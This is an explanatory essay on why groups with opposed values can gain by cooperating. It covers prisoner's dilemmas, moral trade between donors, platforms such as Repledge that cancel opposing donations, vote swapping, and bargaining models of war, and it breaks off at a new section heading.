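# Instrumental reasons to cooperate with groups whose values you do not share

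## The question, and an example with two rival groups

Instrumental cooperation means helping another person or group because doing so serves your own aims, whether or not you care about theirs. Two churches may run a soup kitchen together even though each thinks the other is badly mistaken. A governing party may respect its opponents' rights because it expects to be in opposition some day. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied such arrangements, mostly to find out when they last and when one side does better if it stops cooperating.

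A value system is what a person or group ultimately wants the world to be like. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it would help achieve what the agent already wants, even if neither the act nor its beneficiary matters to the agent in itself. The question is whether an agent has instrumental reasons to help a group whose values it gives no weight, or whose success it counts as a harm. If so, how strong are those reasons compared with its reasons to spend the same effort directly on its own aims?

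The question is old. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued against the Foole, a character who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement once the other side has kept its part. In 1740, David Hume described two farmers with no kindness for each other who both lose their harvests because neither will help first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), philosophers now read these passages as early game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized mathematically in 1944.

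### Two clubs at a fair

Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering, gives a small worked example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). A university holds a fair for altruists of various persuasions. One club promotes the text editor Emacs and another promotes Vi, and each club regards the other's editor as a harm to the world. (Tomasik picked text editors so as not to name any real movement.)

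Each club can spend its time in two ways. An hour of general organising, such as publicity or setting up tables, brings 10 email sign-ups to the Emacs club and 10 to the Vi club. An hour on a club's own booth brings that club 15 sign-ups and the rival none. Each club's payoff is its own sign-ups minus half of the rival's, which measures how good the outcome is by that club's own values.

| Emacs club | Vi club | Emacs sign-ups | Vi sign-ups | Emacs payoff | Vi payoff |
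|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organises | organises | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| organises | own booth | 10 | 25 | −2.5 | 20 |
| own booth | organises | 25 | 10 | 20 | −2.5 |
| own booth | own booth | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The negative number arises when only one club does the organising. If the Emacs club does it, its hour brings 10 sign-ups to each club, and the Vi club gets 15 more from its booth. Ten minus half of 25 is −2.5, so the Emacs club's work has made the world slightly worse by its own standards.

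Now suppose the Emacs club ranks its options by value per hour, as a careful charity or business would. Organising is worth 10 minus 5, which is 5, and the booth is worth 15. The booth is better by 10 points whatever the Vi club does. If the Vi club organises, the Emacs club gets 20 from tending its booth and 10 from organising. If the Vi club tends its own booth, the Emacs club gets 7.5 from the booth and −2.5 from organising. The Vi club faces the same figures and draws the same conclusion, so both tend their booths and end with 7.5 each. If each had spent the hour organising, they would have ended with 10 each.

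Both clubs have done their arithmetic correctly, but each works out its best action while holding everyone else's actions fixed. *Doing good together*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this "single-player" thinking. The assumption is often harmless. A donor whose fellow donors all give out of personal attachment can safely treat their gifts as fixed, because they won't change in response to hers. The assumption fails when the other party does respond, as rival clubs that will meet at next year's fair probably do. If the clubs chose once, separately, and never met again, the booth would keep its 10-point advantage and, according to standard game theory, both should take it, though some decision theorists dispute this.

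### The prisoner's dilemma

The fair is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. A side cooperates when it bears a cost that benefits the other side, here by organising, and defects when it declines to. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone. At the fair these are 20, 10, 7.5 and −2.5. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker then supplied the story about two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing if the other stays silent.

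The payoffs in the game can stand for any goal, not just selfish ones, so two selfless charities can land in the same trap as two bank robbers. The argument also doesn't need a common scale for comparing the players' payoffs. We need to know which outcomes each club prefers, but not whether an Emacs sign-up matters as much as a Vi sign-up. This helps when the groups disagree about what matters.

Many people new to the dilemma feel that the prisoners ought to stay silent. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this is because readers cannot switch off their sympathy for a fellow prisoner, so they imagine a different game from the one in the table. He replaces one prisoner with a machine whose only goal is paperclips. Both sides compete for a substance that humans need to cure a fatal disease and the machine needs to make paperclips. Joint cooperation saves two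 billion people and yields two paperclips, while joint defection saves one billion and yields one. If only humanity defects, it saves three billion people and the machine gets nothing. Few readers will feel that they owe the machine a fair share, but both sides still do better under joint cooperation than under joint defection.

A reply beneath the essay points out that the entries in a payoff table should already include how each player feels about what happens to the other. If the Emacs club cared about Vi users, it would value defecting alone at less than 20. The table describes a club with no such feelings.

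Despite their ill will, both clubs can gain by cooperating at the fair. When they go from running two booths to organising jointly, each club's payoff rises from 7.5 to 10. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one side better off by its own values and no side worse off. Rivals easily come to see their conflict as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and so can miss such improvements. What each side gets if they reach no agreement is called the disagreement point. At the fair it is 7.5 for each club, and neither will accept a deal that gives it less. The Vi club will never agree to organise while the Emacs club tends its own booth, because the Vi club would then get −2.5.

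A group can dislike its rival's success quite a lot and still gain from a bargain with it. Suppose each club subtracts w times its rival's sign-ups from its own, where Tomasik uses w = 1/2. Joint organising gives each club 20(1 − w) and two booths give each 15(1 − w), so joint organising is better for both whenever w is below 1. At w = 1, the two payoffs add up to zero in every row of the table, so the game is zero-sum. Above 1, both clubs would prefer two booths, even though each would get fewer sign-ups.

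Even when w is well below 1, hostility makes the bargain less valuable and harder to keep. If the clubs are indifferent to each other (w = 0), joint organising is worth 5 points more to each than two booths, and a club that defects on a helpful rival also gains 5. At w = ½, the benefit of joint organising falls to 2.5 and the gain from defecting on a helpful rival rises to 10.

The dilemma also depends on how good the private option is. If an hour at the booth brought in 25 sign-ups, two booths would leave each club with 12.5, more than the 10 from organising together, so the clubs would have no reason to cooperate. A commenter on *effective altruism and free riding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this point about a similar example, in which a utilitarian and an environmentalist could both fund a cause they half agree on. The commenter objects that the example works only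 if causes don't differ dramatically in impact. People who think their own best project is many times more valuable than anything both sides want will lose by compromising, unless they think the rival's favourite project does comparable damage.

That seems right, and it means that disagreement alone doesn't show whether two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone has to estimate the payoffs. The commenter also describes an opposite case, in which a powerful rival with very different values has favourite projects that one regards as terrible. Getting that rival to hold back is then worth a good deal.

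### A rule of thumb, and how people behave

Tomasik offers what he calls several weak arguments for the heuristic that you should take any opportunity to "significantly help other value systems at small cost to yourself" and pass up small benefits when taking them would badly damage what others care about. He does not claim to prove that helping others benefits you. The advice applies more strongly the more powerful the other group is, but he advises against continuing to help a group that is defecting against you.

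His own fair is a hard case for this rule. By organising, the Emacs club gives up 10 points and raises the Vi club's payoff by 12.5, so its sacrifice is not small compared with the benefit. The rule better fits easier cases, such as lending the rival club a spare table. How much a club can give up before the sacrifice stops being "small" depends on how reliably the help is returned. That reliability depends heavily on repetition, since a club that gets no help this year can withhold its own next year.

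In *Why altruists should be cooperative*, Vinding (2020) gives similar advice and adds more practical reasons for it. Newcomers are more willing to join a movement that treats outsiders decently, and a needlessly antagonistic movement makes its own values a target for revenge. Vinding also describes cases where altruists should limit cooperation, such as when the other side is aggressive or when accommodation has gone so far that it does harm. Vinding attributes altruists' failure to cooperate partly to bias, because they want to look devoted to their cause and attacking its opponents is a good way to do that.

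Experiments support something like that bias. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, Gershon and Fridman (2022) recruited Americans and Britons with views on divisive issues, including abortion and party politics, and let them alter donations to organisations on both sides. Some of the choices, selected at random, determined real donations. When some participants had to either add a dollar to the opposing organisation's donation or take a dollar from their own side's, only 25.8 percent added the dollar. Participants typically believed that their own side made better use of each dollar, so taking one from it was generally not what they thought best for their cause.

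In a second study, on abortion, the researchers measured how much a participant's own side would have to lose for it to feel as bad as the opponents getting one extra dollar. The average was $3.85. The median was only $1.50, but 28 percent of participants gave up their side's entire $10 donation.

*“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* reports another set of experiments, in which members of rival groups could contribute to their own side and choose, at no extra cost, whether to benefit the other side too. When the groups differed over morality, 85 percent of those who contributed chose to benefit only their own side.

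The aversion seems to apply more to organisations than to people. In *Reply to Kasper et al*, Fridman and Gershon (2023) replicated the original result but accepted a rival team's finding that participants would rather benefit an individual opponent than harm an individual on their own side. The aversion also depends on what participants think their own group approves of. When Gershon and Fridman made participants think their group was more in favour of adding the dollar, 57.7 percent added it, compared with 39.2 percent in the control condition.

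In the donation studies, the opposing organisation gave nothing back, so participants were not turning down a beneficial trade. Their reluctance still matters to any leader who has made a good deal with a rival group and must persuade their own members to accept it.

### Which reasons count as instrumental

Tomasik lists nine reasons to be nice. A simple way to sort them is by whether they leave the agent's own payoffs unchanged. Three that do are the prospect of repeated dealings, the value of a good reputation, and the hope that small acts of tolerance add a little to peace between larger groups. The Emacs club can act on any of these without thinking any better of Vi.

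Tomasik has in mind the other side's gratitude and guilt. People tend to repay those who helped them even when they have nothing further to gain, which makes them safer partners for someone who feels neither emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two people have exchanged promises. The one who must act first may feel no guilt herself, but if she knows that her partner would feel too guilty to cheat someone who had kept her word, she does best by keeping it. If the Emacs club's own members would feel guilty about letting the Vi club down, however, that guilt changes their payoffs, and their reason to cooperate is no longer purely instrumental.

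Some entries are harder to classify. Tomasik argues that society would be better, even by your own values, if everyone helped other value systems when they could do so at little sacrifice. That is true, but both clubs at the fair would also gain if both organised, and that alone gave neither a reason to go first. The argument becomes instrumental only when he adds that one group's conduct influences others and strengthens a norm. His appeal to common sense is better read as evidence that the rule has worked for people than as a separate reason to follow it.

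Caspar Oesterheld contributed the entry on superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that agents who reason like you will make the same choice. It counts as instrumental because it does not change the payoffs. It is the most disputed item on the list because one agent's choice may have no effect on the other's.

Two entries fall outside the question. Utilitarians care about other people's well-being or the satisfaction of their preferences, so they consider it bad when something happens that many people think wrong. That is a reason to help, but it depends on giving weight to what others want, and the question was about an agent who gives none. Moral uncertainty concerns the agent's beliefs about what is valuable. The agent might have held the rival view with other genes or another upbringing, and the view's popularity is some evidence that the agent would come to hold it after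 more reflection. An agent who reasons this way helps the other group in case the group is right. Tomasik thinks that the utilitarian argument is probably too weak to justify much cooperation by itself, and that the case for cooperation would hold without moral uncertainty.

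## Trading concessions on what each side cares about less

The two clubs at the fair could gain from each other because general organising helped them both. Groups with no such shared project can also gain if they care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees. Each can concede on what matters little to it but a lot to the other. In ordinary trade, someone who prefers raspberries can swap blueberries for raspberries with someone who has the opposite taste, and both enjoy their fruit more. In *Moral Trade*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2015) applied this idea to moral disagreement, defining moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views."

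### A vegetarian and a donor

In Ord's first case, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he enjoys many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mostly for convenience. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year to fight it, but she wouldn't give 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. They agree that she will give the 1 percent and he will stop eating meat. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year each asks how the other is keeping up.

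Suppose Victoria gains 10 points by her own values if Paul gives up meat and loses 3 by making the donation, while Paul gains 8 points by his own values from the donation and loses 2 by giving up meat. Both accept the trade because she comes out 7 points ahead and he comes out 6 ahead.

The same figures make the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma. Victoria would get 10 points instead of 7 if Paul gave up meat and she secretly kept her money. Paul would get 8 instead of 6 if she donated and he ate meat in private.

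In the draft article *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist who has tested people's willingness to make moral trades, describes each party as conceding something it doesn't care about. Victoria, a vegetarian who doesn't care what software she uses, gives up proprietary software for a year, and Paul, who campaigns for open-source software and doesn't care what he eats, gives up meat. People who swap berries are glad that their tastes differ, since they would otherwise compete for the same fruit, but Victoria would rather Paul came round to her view. Pelc therefore considers moral trade always second best to agreement. He also counts a trade as moral only if the parties care about what each other does. A Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days are making an ordinary trade, because neither minds what the other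 does on those days.

### Cancelling opposed donations

In Ord's second case, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out, and suggests that both give to Oxfam, which they both admire. Each would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 go to each side of the fight, so they agree.

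The two planned gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 of it to match Rebecca's and still give $9,000 to gun control. If the gun control charity were twice as effective per dollar, Rebecca could redirect her $1,000 in exchange for Christopher redirecting $500.

The trade is less straightforward if each donor thinks their own side spends money better, as participants in Gershon and Fridman's donation experiments typically did. Ord addresses this in a footnote. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each believe their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then value $1,000 for each side the same as $500 for her side and nothing for the other. She should agree to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her lobby, and the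 same goes for Christopher.

The same calculation works for any degree of confidence in one's own side. If Rebecca thinks her side is k times as effective as the other, the two political gifts are together worth 1,000 × (1 − 1/k) dollars to her side. She should accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than (1 − 1/k)/2 of a dollar to her lobby. That threshold is 0.25 at k = 2 and 0.45 at k = 10. Even if she thinks her opponents waste every cent, the deal replaces $1,000 for her lobby with $2,000 for Oxfam, so she should accept whenever she thinks a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than half a dollar to her lobby.

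### Coin tosses and side payments

Sometimes every joint project leaves one side worse off than no deal. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own cause. They would achieve more by working together on either cause, but each slightly prefers working alone to joining the other's project. The following table illustrates his example with invented numbers.

| Plan | Value to first person | Value to second person |
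|---|---|---|
| Work separately | 10 | 10 |
| Both work on first person's project | 16 | 8 |
| Both work on second person's project | 8 | 16 |
| Toss a coin for the project | 12 | 12 |
| First person's project, plus a $250 side payment | 13.5 | 13 |

If the choice came up every week, they could take turns. If it comes up once, they can toss a coin, which gives each an expected 12. A biased coin can also work, because both expect to do better than by working separately as long as the first person's project has between a one-quarter and a three-quarter chance of being chosen.

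They can also work on the first person's project and have the first person redirect some charitable giving to a charity of the second person's choice. In the table, each $100 redirected lowers the first person's score by one point and raises the second person's by two. A payment of $250 then leaves both better off than the coin toss would. If each $100 raised the second person's score by only half a point, however, both would do better with the coin toss. Ord expects side payments to beat lotteries in most cases like his.

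### Two kinds of trust

Whoever loses the coin toss has an obvious reason to leave and work alone. Ord uses the term factual trust for confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Greengrocers and their customers need it too, but they exchange money and vegetables at the same moment. Victoria can't watch Paul's meals, and their arrangement has no end date. Occasional checks help, since someone who wants the deal to continue has a reason to keep to it. The parties can also deposit money with a third person and forfeit it if they break the deal. A large enough deposit deters cheating even when the chance of getting caught is small.

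Ord observes that someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise makes a good trading partner. An unenforceable promise is riskier coming from someone who judges every act by its results, because they may conclude that breaking it does more good than keeping it.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done what it is offering anyway. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian for his health, Victoria gains nothing from the trade. The blogger jefftk points out in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) that this worry hardly arises in a shop, because nobody suspects that the store would have given them the milk for free. It does arise with charities, because a charity may truthfully report what it did with a donation, but the donor also needs to know whether someone else would have paid if she hadn't.

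Receipts and contracts don't help here, because they record what people did, not what they would have done without the deal. Even Paul may not know what he would have been eating in three years' time. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal is short and the parties are friends who trust each other's honest guesses. But he also mentions that friends tend to want what the other wants, so a friend is more likely to have done the favour for nothing.

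In the gun case, whether Rebecca should accept the deal depends on how likely she thinks Christopher was to give his $1,000 to gun control without it. Suppose she puts that chance at q, believes he would otherwise have given the money to Oxfam anyway, and thinks both lobbies are equally effective. She should then accept only if she values a dollar to Oxfam at more than (1 − q)/(1 + q) of a dollar to her lobby. If she is certain he would have given to gun control, any positive value is enough. If q is one half, she must value a dollar to Oxfam more than a third as much as a dollar to her lobby. If she is certain he would have given to Oxfam anyway, the deal only moves her own money to Oxfam, so she should accept only if she prefers Oxfam to her lobby.

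DuelGood, a new nonprofit, ran into this problem when it asked for comments on its plans in *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*. It pairs, say, a $100 donation meant for Planned Parenthood with a $100 donation meant for the conservative group Focus on the Family, and sends the $200 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. One commenter replied that someone who already planned to give to GiveWell's charities could pose as a gun rights donor and block a real donation to gun control without giving up anything. Another added that such people have a stronger incentive to join than honest donors do, so they could crowd honest donors out.

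The second commenter suggested collecting the money first and forwarding it to the named political group if no match turns up. An impostor would then risk funding a cause he doesn't care about. But someone who planned to give $500 to a gun group and $500 to GiveWell's charities could still exploit the platform by putting $500 through it, seeing where it went, and sending the other $500 to whichever didn't get the first.

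Eric Neyman, who tried to set up a similar platform for political campaigns in 2020, considered sending only half of the matched money to charity. An impostor's $100, once matched, would then bring charity $100 in total, the same as a direct gift. But this would also halve the benefit for honest donors, and it wouldn't deter an impostor who cares a little about politics as well as charity.

### Hiding how much a deal is worth

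Even partners who trust each other's promises may lose a lot by haggling over the terms. Paul will get a larger donation if he convinces Victoria that he loves steak, and Victoria will pay less if she pretends to be nearly indifferent. If both exaggerate too much, they walk away from a deal that would have suited them.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller of a single object, neither of whom knows what it is worth to the other. They looked for rules that would bring about a sale whenever the buyer valued the object more than the seller did, and that would give both a reason to take part and to report their valuations honestly. They proved that, in general, no such rules exist unless an outsider puts in money. The theorem applies when the parties can't be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. If both knew that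 the buyer would pay at least $600 and that the seller would accept $400, they could settle on $500.

Suppose the most Victoria would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000, and so is the least Paul would accept. A friend sets the donation at $500 and asks each of them to answer yes or no. Neither can gain by lying, but both say yes only a quarter of the time, even though a deal that would benefit both exists half the time. The deals they miss tend to be the less valuable ones, so the fixed price still captures three-quarters of the total possible gain. Private information usually wastes some of the benefit from trade, but not all of it.

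Later economists found ways around the theorem. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that money is worth the same to people however much they have, and showed that fully efficient trade is possible if people's preferences don't depend too heavily on what they privately know. A later version of the paper also cites results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. That favours large platforms over private bargains, at least on this point. Ord suggests a platform where a donor could offer up to $6,000 and agree to cancel each dollar against 80 cents from the other side, much as traders post prices on a stock exchange. But strangers on such a platform have little basis for counterfactual trust.

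### Votes and debts

People already make some trades of this kind. An independent senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for one policy she cares about intensely. Each side needs to trust the other only until all the votes have been held.

Ordinary voters have tried such trades too, using websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair that matched voters in different states during the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In 2000, Ralph Nader ran to the left of the Democrat Al Gore. A Gore supporter in a safe state could agree to vote for Nader in return for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the election, and the vote Nader received in exchange counted just as much towards the 5 percent national share he needed for federal funding. Both voters also preferred Gore to George W. Bush,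 which made the trade easier.

Several vote-swapping sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Porter v. Bowen*, that the First Amendment protects honest vote swaps in which no money changes hands. The ruling did not solve the problem of factual trust, because a secret ballot prevents either voter from proving that they kept the bargain.

Pelc also discusses trades between parties that value the same thing to different degrees. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Governments and conservation groups have since made more than 140 of these debt-for-nature swaps. Bolivia may well have valued its forest, but a poor country gives up more by leaving land undeveloped, so a foreign group that cared more about the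 forest could pay enough to make conservation worthwhile. Pelc interprets the labour and environmental clauses in modern trade agreements similarly. Poorer countries adopt standards that voters in richer countries care about, in exchange for access to those countries' markets. He concedes that others see these clauses as disguised protectionism, and the motive can't be determined from the clauses alone.

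### Why Repledge never ran

Repledge, a company that tax law professor Eric Zolt founded with two colleagues, is the closest anyone has come to a public market for cases like Rebecca and Christopher's. Supporters of opposing candidates would pledge money on its website and each name a charity. If one candidate's supporters pledged $1,000 and the other's $700, Repledge would send $1,400 to the chosen charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate.

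The design handled factual trust well, because a payment company would place a hold on each donor's card and nobody could withdraw a pledge after that. The design also gave some protection against impostors, since any unmatched share of their money would go to the candidate they had named.

Ord and Pelc disagree about why Repledge failed. Ord writes that the founders took the site down before it made any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Pelc writes that regulators eventually approved the platform but the founders lacked the money to run it. Records of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, show that each account fits a different period.

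Zolt first asked for the FEC's opinion in March 2012. One version of the FEC's *AO 2012-08 Draft* (2012) would have allowed the plan. A rival draft would have forbidden it, on the ground that a corporation may not help people make contributions to candidates. An opinion needs four votes, and the commissioners split three to three. The FEC's docket, *AO 2012-08* (2012), records that they issued no opinion.

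Zolt asked the FEC again in August 2015, stating in his *Repledge Advisory Opinion Request* (2015) that Repledge would not go ahead without a favourable answer. The FEC gave him one on 9 November, the month after Ord's article appeared. Its *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) allowed Repledge to operate in the 2016 presidential election, provided it treated both candidates alike.

Ord was therefore right about 2012, but the lack of an FEC opinion can't explain the failure after November 2015. A lack of money may not fully explain it either. Zolt and his co-founder Jonathan DiBenedetto told Neyman in 2020 that their main obstacle had been legal, because the parties stood to lose donations and would very likely sue, and because the FEC's ruling was open to more than one interpretation. The two explanations overlap, since a company that expects lawsuits needs money for lawyers. Zolt gave Neyman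 a rough estimate of $250,000 for the money needed, with legal work probably the largest part, while Pelc reports an estimate from Repledge's founder of $2 million, mostly for a credit card payment system.

Repledge never tested whether donors would use it in large numbers. A commenter on Neyman's post who raises money for political causes doubted they would. Committed partisans could get around the bargain by spending on politics in other ways, such as giving to outside groups.

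### Would people agree to it?

In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments on whether Americans would make a deal with a political opponent. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone who planned to give $100 to the other side. A mutual friend suggested that both give to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, 86 percent agreed, compared with 73 percent when they were pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

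Pelc also asked what might make people hesitate. The most common worry was that Taylor wouldn't keep the bargain, which 27 percent chose in the party version and 23 percent in the abortion version. He concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. They do in both versions, but by much less in the abortion version, where 29 percent said either that the deal would betray their beliefs or that people shouldn't make deals over moral and political beliefs at all, compared with 18 percent in the party version. No option covered counterfactual trust, and the scenario stated as a fact that Taylor intended to give to the other side.

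Researchers study those moral objections in work on sacred values, which people refuse to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. Pelc draws on experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, in which people who had seen a sacred value compromised affirmed it more strongly afterwards. Ord anticipates this difficulty and suggests that a moral market might use a special currency that people could spend only on moral services, so nobody would have to put a dollar price on a principle.

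Pelc may have set off this reaction by accident. Before describing the deal, he told some participants that members of Congress routinely trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal. Instead, they became less willing to accept the deal. He suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of a taboo against bargaining with principles, or that they may dislike vote trading in Congress and have carried that dislike over to the deal.

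In favour of the first explanation, Pelc reports that the prompt put off people who judge acts by duty and had no effect on those who judge them by results. The estimated effect was −0.21 in the first group and close to zero in the second, but the confidence interval for the second ran from −0.22 to 0.23. The second group could therefore have been put off just as much, so his figures are weaker support than they look.

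The second experiment made the deal harder to accept. Pelc ran it in the first four days of November 2024, just before the presidential election, with 2,139 people who described themselves as Democrats or Republicans. The charity was now a programme to conserve public parks, which he expected to arouse less enthusiasm. Even so, 83 percent agreed, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones, who matter most because they are the most likely to be donors.

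Participants learned that their counterpart, Alex, was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the other party. Pelc had predicted that a more committed opponent would make the deal more attractive, since stopping that person's donation would seem a greater moral gain. Alex's level of commitment made no difference, with 83 percent agreeing to the deal when he was committed and 82 percent when he was moderate. Pelc suggests that people's dislike of fervent opponents cancelled out the extra moral gain.

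But his prediction doesn't follow from his model. In the model, a donor's payoff is γ × (own party's donation − rival party's donation) + α × (money for parks), where γ measures how strongly the donor feels about politics and α how much she values parks. Without a deal, each party gets $100, the political terms cancel, and her payoff is zero. With a deal, the $200 goes to parks instead and her payoff is 200α. She therefore gains 200α however strongly she feels about politics. Her opponent's γ doesn't affect her gain either, because a committed opponent withholds the same $100 from his party as a moderate one does.

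Strength of feeling does matter in the model once somebody might cheat. A donor who keeps her word while her opponent breaks his ends up with 100 × (α − γ), which falls as γ rises. She should accept only if she thinks the chance of cheating is below 2α/(α + γ). With α at 0.2, that limit is one in three for a donor whose γ is 1 and one in eight for a donor whose γ is 3. This could explain why strong partisans agreed less often, although they may also have thought that their own party spends money better. Committed opponents are also more tempted to cheat, so in the model people have a reason to be warier of them, the reverse of what Pelc predicted.

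All these choices were hypothetical, and someone who says yes in a survey may still ignore a fundraising email from a platform like Repledge. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that most Americans find such deals repugnant in principle.

Pelc also asked whether a completed trade softens people's attitudes to the other party. In the draft, the effect was positive but not statistically significant. A later conference abstract by Pelc, in *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, reports evidence that trading may itself reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance. But it describes the same two-survey design and the same combined sample size, so the earlier null result is a reason for caution.

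### Fewer issues to trade

Both kinds of trade need something outside the main dispute. Victoria and Paul each had an issue they cared less about and could concede, and Rebecca and Christopher both admired Oxfam. Pelc worries that polarisation is removing such issues. Many conservatives used to care intensely about economic freedom but hold moderate social views, or hold strict social views but care about conservation. As views on religion, climate and even vaccination line up with party, people have fewer issues on which they can easily concede to the other side, and fewer charities that both sides admire.

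To find charities for his surveys, Pelc looked for the views least correlated with party in the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion. He settled on public health, animal welfare and conservation. The high acceptance rates suggest that Americans still have enough common ground for simple deals, though Pelc had chosen the charities to provide that common ground.

### Goods that many people value a little

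Common ground can produce much larger gains when many people share it. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants such a thing benefits from it, whoever pays. Milton Friedman made the point about poverty in 1962, writing that we might all be willing to give to the poor provided everyone else did.

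In Forethought's example, set in the far future, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of the shared good, worth 1,000,000 to them. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they care very little about the shared good.

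If two people each value resources in proportion to their quantity, a trade between them can usually do no more than double the value each gets. Suppose two people own a galaxy each, and one wants pleasure in the universe while the other wants freedom. At best, they make both galaxies almost perfect by both standards, and each gets almost two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. Ord describes Victoria's bargain as having a similar effect, roughly doubling her impact on animal suffering. The limit doesn't apply to opponents like Rebecca and Christopher, because their separate efforts cancel out and a trade can more than double the little they achieve.

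With a million people, free-riding becomes very tempting. Someone who keeps running her own simulations while everyone else switches gets 999,999 from the shared good plus 1,000 from her simulations, 999 more than if she had switched too. Everyone has the same incentive, so the agreement collapses unless there is some way to enforce it.

Governments prevent free-riding on shared goods through taxes, but they also tax people who don't want those goods. Forethought hoped voluntary contracts would do better, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even change their own values so that they no longer wanted a good and had no reason to pay for it. Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

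How far cooperation reaches also depends on whom people have most in common with. Forethought describes a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits that everyone values. That person does better by joining with a billion fellow nationalists than with all ten billion people on Earth, because the larger group is only ten times the size. Some groups might also jointly fund things that others hate, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

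The thousandfold gain depends on people continuing to spend on whatever brings them the most value per dollar, however much of it they already have. Forethought acknowledges that many people don't behave like this. They seem to set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes and rarely raise it much when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had thought. If people in the future spend the same way, they will not spend more on the shared good even if an agreement makes each dollar achieve a million times as much.

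## Dividing control instead of fighting for it

Rebecca and Christopher could drop their fight over gun control because they both admired Oxfam. Groups that want to control the same territory, government or endowment may have no such alternative. They still have a reason to settle, because fighting uses up things both sides value. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two sides who both know that a war will bring losses don't avoid them by agreeing on a division beforehand.

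The political scientist James Fearon draws his examples from wars between states, but his model fits any contest in which both sides lose something by competing and the winner takes the prize. He notes that economists explain lawsuits the same way. If both parties know roughly how a trial would end, they can settle and save the lawyers' fees.

### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins it otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from the fighting itself. A therefore expects p − a from a fight, and B expects 1 − p − b. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B prefers any division that gives A less than p + b to fighting, because B keeps the rest. Both sides therefore do better by dividing the prize than by fighting if A's share is between p − a and p + b, which Fearon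 calls the bargaining range.

If p is 0.6, a is 0.1 and b is 0.15, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.25. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than fighting. That range is 0.25 wide, which is the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

So to explain a war, we need to say what prevented a deal that both sides would have preferred, not just show that somebody expected to profit from fighting. Suppose A now holds only 0.3 of the prize. War looks attractive to A, since it can expect 0.5. But both A and B would rather raise A's share to 0.55 than fight.

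Groups that disagree passionately still have deals available, but fewer of them, because a and b measure the damage from fighting relative to the value of the prize. The same damage matters less to a side that cares more about winning. If both sides came to value the prize five times as much while the damage stayed the same, the range of deals would shrink from 0.25 to 0.05.

### Aims that only partly clash

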